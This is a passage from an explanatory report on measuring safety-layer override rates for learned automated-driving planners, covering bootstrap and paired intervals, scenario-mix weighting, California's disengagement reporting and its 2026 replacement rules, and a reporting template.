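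A more general method is to resample whole drives, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap. The tester draws ten drives at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, adds up their episodes and kilometres, and calculates the rate. The tester repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each drive's cycles stay together, so the method needs no model of how they depend on each other. It works for any of the rates, including the override time share. With only about ten drives, it tends to give intervals that are somewhat too narrow.

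In simulation, the unit to resample is usually the scenario or the random start. Zhou and colleagues ran twelve controllers from each of 200 starts, which gave 2,400 cruise-control runs per filter. Their bootstrap resampled the starts, keeping the twelve runs from each one together. Adding a safety margin to their filter raised the share of safe runs by 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 5.5. Their main results table gives no intervals for the share of corrected steps.

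When scenarios are consecutive pieces of one drive, as in the invented log, neighbouring pieces share weather and traffic. Resampling the 120 pieces would be better than resampling cycles, but it can't show how much the rate varies between drives. The interval of 1.03 to 2.38 per km has the same limitation.

Readers cannot work out even a rough interval from a time share without an episode count. For example, Vitelli and colleagues reported a share of 7.9% for SafetyNet's road test, or 47 minutes of about 10 hours of driving. If each episode lasted 5 seconds, there would be around 570 episodes, and the Poisson interval for the share would be roughly 7.3% to 8.6%. If each lasted a minute, there would be 47 episodes, and the interval would be 5.8% to 10.4%.

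### Comparing two planners

A fair comparison of two planners uses the same version of the safety layer, with the same settings, for both. A different reaction time in the layer's safe-distance formula could easily affect the override rate more than the choice of planner does. If each planner was trained with its own layer, a shared layer may favour one of them, so the tester can run both planners under both layers and publish all four rates.

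Both planners should also drive the same scenarios from the same starts, and the analysis should use the pairing. Suppose planner A has an override in 21 of 120 scenarios and planner B in 13:

| | B has no override | B has an override |
|---|---:|---:|
| A has no override | 98 | 1 |
| A has an override | 9 | 12 |

A's rate is 17.5% and B's is 10.8%, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. If the tester treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference is −2.1 to 15.4 points, so the planners might be equally good. But 110 of the scenarios had the same outcome for both, and the whole difference comes from the other ten. The paired interval is

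(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b = 9 is the number of scenarios in which only A had an override, c = 1 is the number in which only B did, and n = 120. This gives 1.6 to 11.7 points, which excludes zero. The formula is rough for so few differing scenarios, but an exact calculation agrees with it. If the planners were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen only about 2% of the time.

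For override time, the tester can subtract B's overridden seconds from A's in each scenario and then resample the scenarios.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two planners are equally good. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, an adaptive filter's rate of safe runs was 2.2 points lower than a fixed one's, with an interval from 5.6 points lower to 0.6 points higher. They conclude the result shows neither superiority nor equivalence. To claim that two planners are equivalent, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and run enough scenarios for the whole interval to fall inside that limit.

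Testing many versions of a planner can produce apparent differences by chance. Among 20 comparisons between equally good planners, one will on average show a significant difference at the 95% level. Choosing the main comparison before the runs helps, as does keeping some scenarios that nobody used for tuning.

### The effect of the scenario mix

A planner's overall override rate is the average of its rates in different types of scene, weighted by each type's share of the driving. Suppose the safety layer overrides a planner in 10% of cycles in hard scenes and 1% in easy ones. The same planner and layer would have a rate of 5.5% on a benchmark that is half hard scenes, but 0.5% + 0.95% = 1.45% in traffic that is only 5% hard scenes.

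The mix can even reverse a ranking:

| | Hard scenes | Easy scenes | Benchmark, 50% hard | Traffic, 5% hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner A | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 1.45% |
| Planner B | 8% | 1.5% | 4.75% | 1.83% |

Planner B looks better on the benchmark, but the safety layer would override it more often in traffic. The two planners have equal override rates when 20% of the driving is hard. Publishing the rate for each type of scene lets readers weight the rates by how common each type is on their own roads.

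The weights have to match the denominator. They are shares of distance for a rate per km and shares of time for a time share. Hard scenes are often slow, so they usually make up a larger share of time than of distance.

Reweighting a hard benchmark to represent traffic can leave a very uncertain result. Suppose the benchmark has 60 hard scenarios and 60 easy ones, and overrides occur in 10% of hard scenarios and 1% of easy ones. The traffic estimate gives 95% of the weight to the easy scenarios, but there is a better than even chance that none of those 60 contains an override. If none does, the 3/N rule puts the easy rate anywhere from zero to 5%. Even if the hard rate is known to be exactly 10%, the traffic rate could then be anywhere from 0.5% to about 5.3%. A tester who wants a figure for ordinary traffic therefore needs a lot of easy driving, even though most of it is uneventful.

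### California's disengagement reports

In California, companies published intervention counts without matching definitions or routes. Until 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses automated vehicles, required companies testing them to file an annual report on "disengagements".

The old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology detected a failure or when safety required the test driver to take over at once. For driverless vehicles, it covered deactivations that safety required. Companies had to describe the cause and the type of road, and state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the disengagement. They also had to report how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month.

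The disengagement reports included deactivations by the technology itself as well as human takeovers, although most public discussion treated them as counts of human takeovers alone. They did not include overrides inside the software, because the automated system keeps driving during an override. A car could therefore have had no reported disengagements even if its fallback controller drove half the trip.

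9to5Mac's *Apple ranks worst in self-driving car disengagements, California DMV data shows* (2019) reports 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Apple, nearly 10,000 times Waymo's rate of 0.09. The companies reported these figures themselves. Apple had objected in 2017 that the reporting rules did not give the public clear data on safety.

In the last round, which covered December 2024 to November 2025, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026) compared three companies. Poisson intervals for its figures are easy to add:

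| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 100,000 miles | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 155 | 136 to 176 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 5.2 | 4.5 to 6.0 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 |

The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the differences. But the intervals account only for chance, not for differences in the roads companies drive on or in how they apply the definition.

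Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in the data. This average does not support Consumer Watchdog's further claim that the cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". If disengagements occurred at a constant rate, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns against such rankings, describing the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits, which allow commercial service. Leaving out deployment driving matters a great deal for Waymo. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the company drove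 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, far more than its test mileage.

The definition also left room for judgement about whether safety required a takeover. A cautious company might report every case in which a test driver took over because a cyclist looked unsteady, while another might decide that the car would have coped. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old requirement more broadly than the rule was worded, as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". It explains that the department dropped the requirement because it gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies and other interested parties had argued for the replacement, partly to avoid reporting routine deactivations.

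### What California requires instead

The California DMV adopted its new autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), and disengagement reports have ended. Under the schedule in the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting for test vehicles began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports for deployed vehicles were due by September 30.

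California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the text for test vehicles. The table sets out the main events that companies must report, and when an override inside the software would show up among them:

| Event | What triggers a report | When an override would appear |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Only if the driver also takes over |
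| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in a travel lane and can't continue without someone driving or retrieving it | Only if the vehicle gets stuck |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 m/s, with braking above 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Only if the braking is this hard |
| Collision | A crash that federal reporting rules cover | Only if the vehicle crashes |

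Companies also report their autonomous miles. Deployed vehicles have similar reports but none for hard braking.

None of the regular reports the DMV lists, for testing or deployment, counts overrides inside the software. The braking report comes closest. It records what kind of object the system perceived, with "no recognized object" as one option, so it may reveal braking for phantom obstacles. But it does not record whether the learned planner or the safety layer braked. It also misses gentler overrides, such as braking at 4 m/s² for two seconds, which slows the car by 8 m/s.

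The braking rule is a clearly better definition, because two companies with the same recorded motion should reach the same count. The system-failure rule still depends on what a company considers a malfunction. But it requires companies to report failures regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened, which probably removes one way of leaving events out.

The denominator is still a weakness because braking events count only on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph, while companies report total autonomous miles without breaking them down by speed limit. Suppose two companies each have 10 braking events per 1,000 miles on the faster roads. If one drives 80% of its miles there and the other 20%, dividing by total miles gives rates of 8 and 2 per 1,000 miles. Anyone comparing the companies would need to know how many miles each drove on those roads.

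### The UN regulation

A UN forum adopted an international regulation on fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* also mentions in-service monitoring, event reporting and data storage.

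These descriptions are too general to settle whether a refusal by the safety layer is a reportable event. A manufacturer would have to check the text of the regulation and any safety standard its safety case relies on. An override rate could be useful evidence in a safety case even if no rule requires one.

### A reporting template

The template below lists what a reader needs to interpret an override rate or compare it with another. The last column fills it in for the 30-minute drive, and "Missing" marks anything that can't be determined from that drive's log.

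| Item | Why readers need it | The 30-minute drive |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and layer versions | A change to either can change the rate | Missing |
| Layer type and assumptions | Stricter assumptions cause more overrides, and only a proof makes a layer verified | Fail-safe layer; proof, reaction time and braking limits missing |
| Override definition | Rejected plans can greatly outnumber overrides | The vehicle leaves the motion that the planner proposed and the layer accepted |
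| Merging rule | Chattering can inflate the episode count | Gaps under 1 s merged; 60 runs became 24 episodes |
| Plan rejection rate | It shows how often the planner proposes something unacceptable | 2,700 of 18,000 cycles, 15% |
| Override time share | It shows how much of the driving was under override | 90 of 1,800 s, 5% |
| Episodes per hour and per km | They show how often passengers feel an override begin | 48 per hour, 1.6 per km |
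| Scenario share, with scenario length | It shows whether overrides were spread out or concentrated | 21 of 120 scenarios of 15 s, 17.5% |
| Encounter share | It allows for how often the planner had a chance to go wrong | 24 of 48 encounters, 50% |
| Episode lengths | Many short overrides and a few long ones can have the same time share | Mean 3.75 s; median and longest missing |
| Correction size | A slight adjustment and an emergency stop both count as one override | Missing |
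| Causes | Software faults and real hazards need different repairs | Missing |
| Needless share | A high rate may come from an overcautious layer | Missing |
| Cases with no safe action | The layer's protection may fail in these | Missing |
| Planner-only result | It shows how the planner drives without protection | Missing |
| Fallback-only result | It shows how much of the result the layer achieves with a trivial planner | Missing |
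| Collisions and progress | A planner can avoid overrides by hardly moving | Mean speed 30 km/h; collisions missing |
| Scenario mix | Hard scenes raise the rate | Rates for hard and easy scenes missing |
| Interval and resampling unit | Chance could explain a difference between two rates | 1.03 to 2.38 episodes per km within this drive; variation between drives missing |

Several of the gaps would have been easy to avoid. Testers can record versions, settings, causes, correction sizes and cases with no safe action by adding fields to the log before the drive. Measuring the share of overrides that were needless, and how the planner and the fallback each perform alone, takes further simulation runs. Measuring the variation between drives takes more drives.

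If there is room for only one sentence, it should include the count, the exposure, the merging rule and the interval. For the invented drive, it could read: "On one 15 km drive, the safety layer overrode the learned planner in 24 episodes (1.6 per km, 95% Poisson interval 1.03 to 2.38, overrides less than 1 second apart merged), which took up 5% of the driving time."
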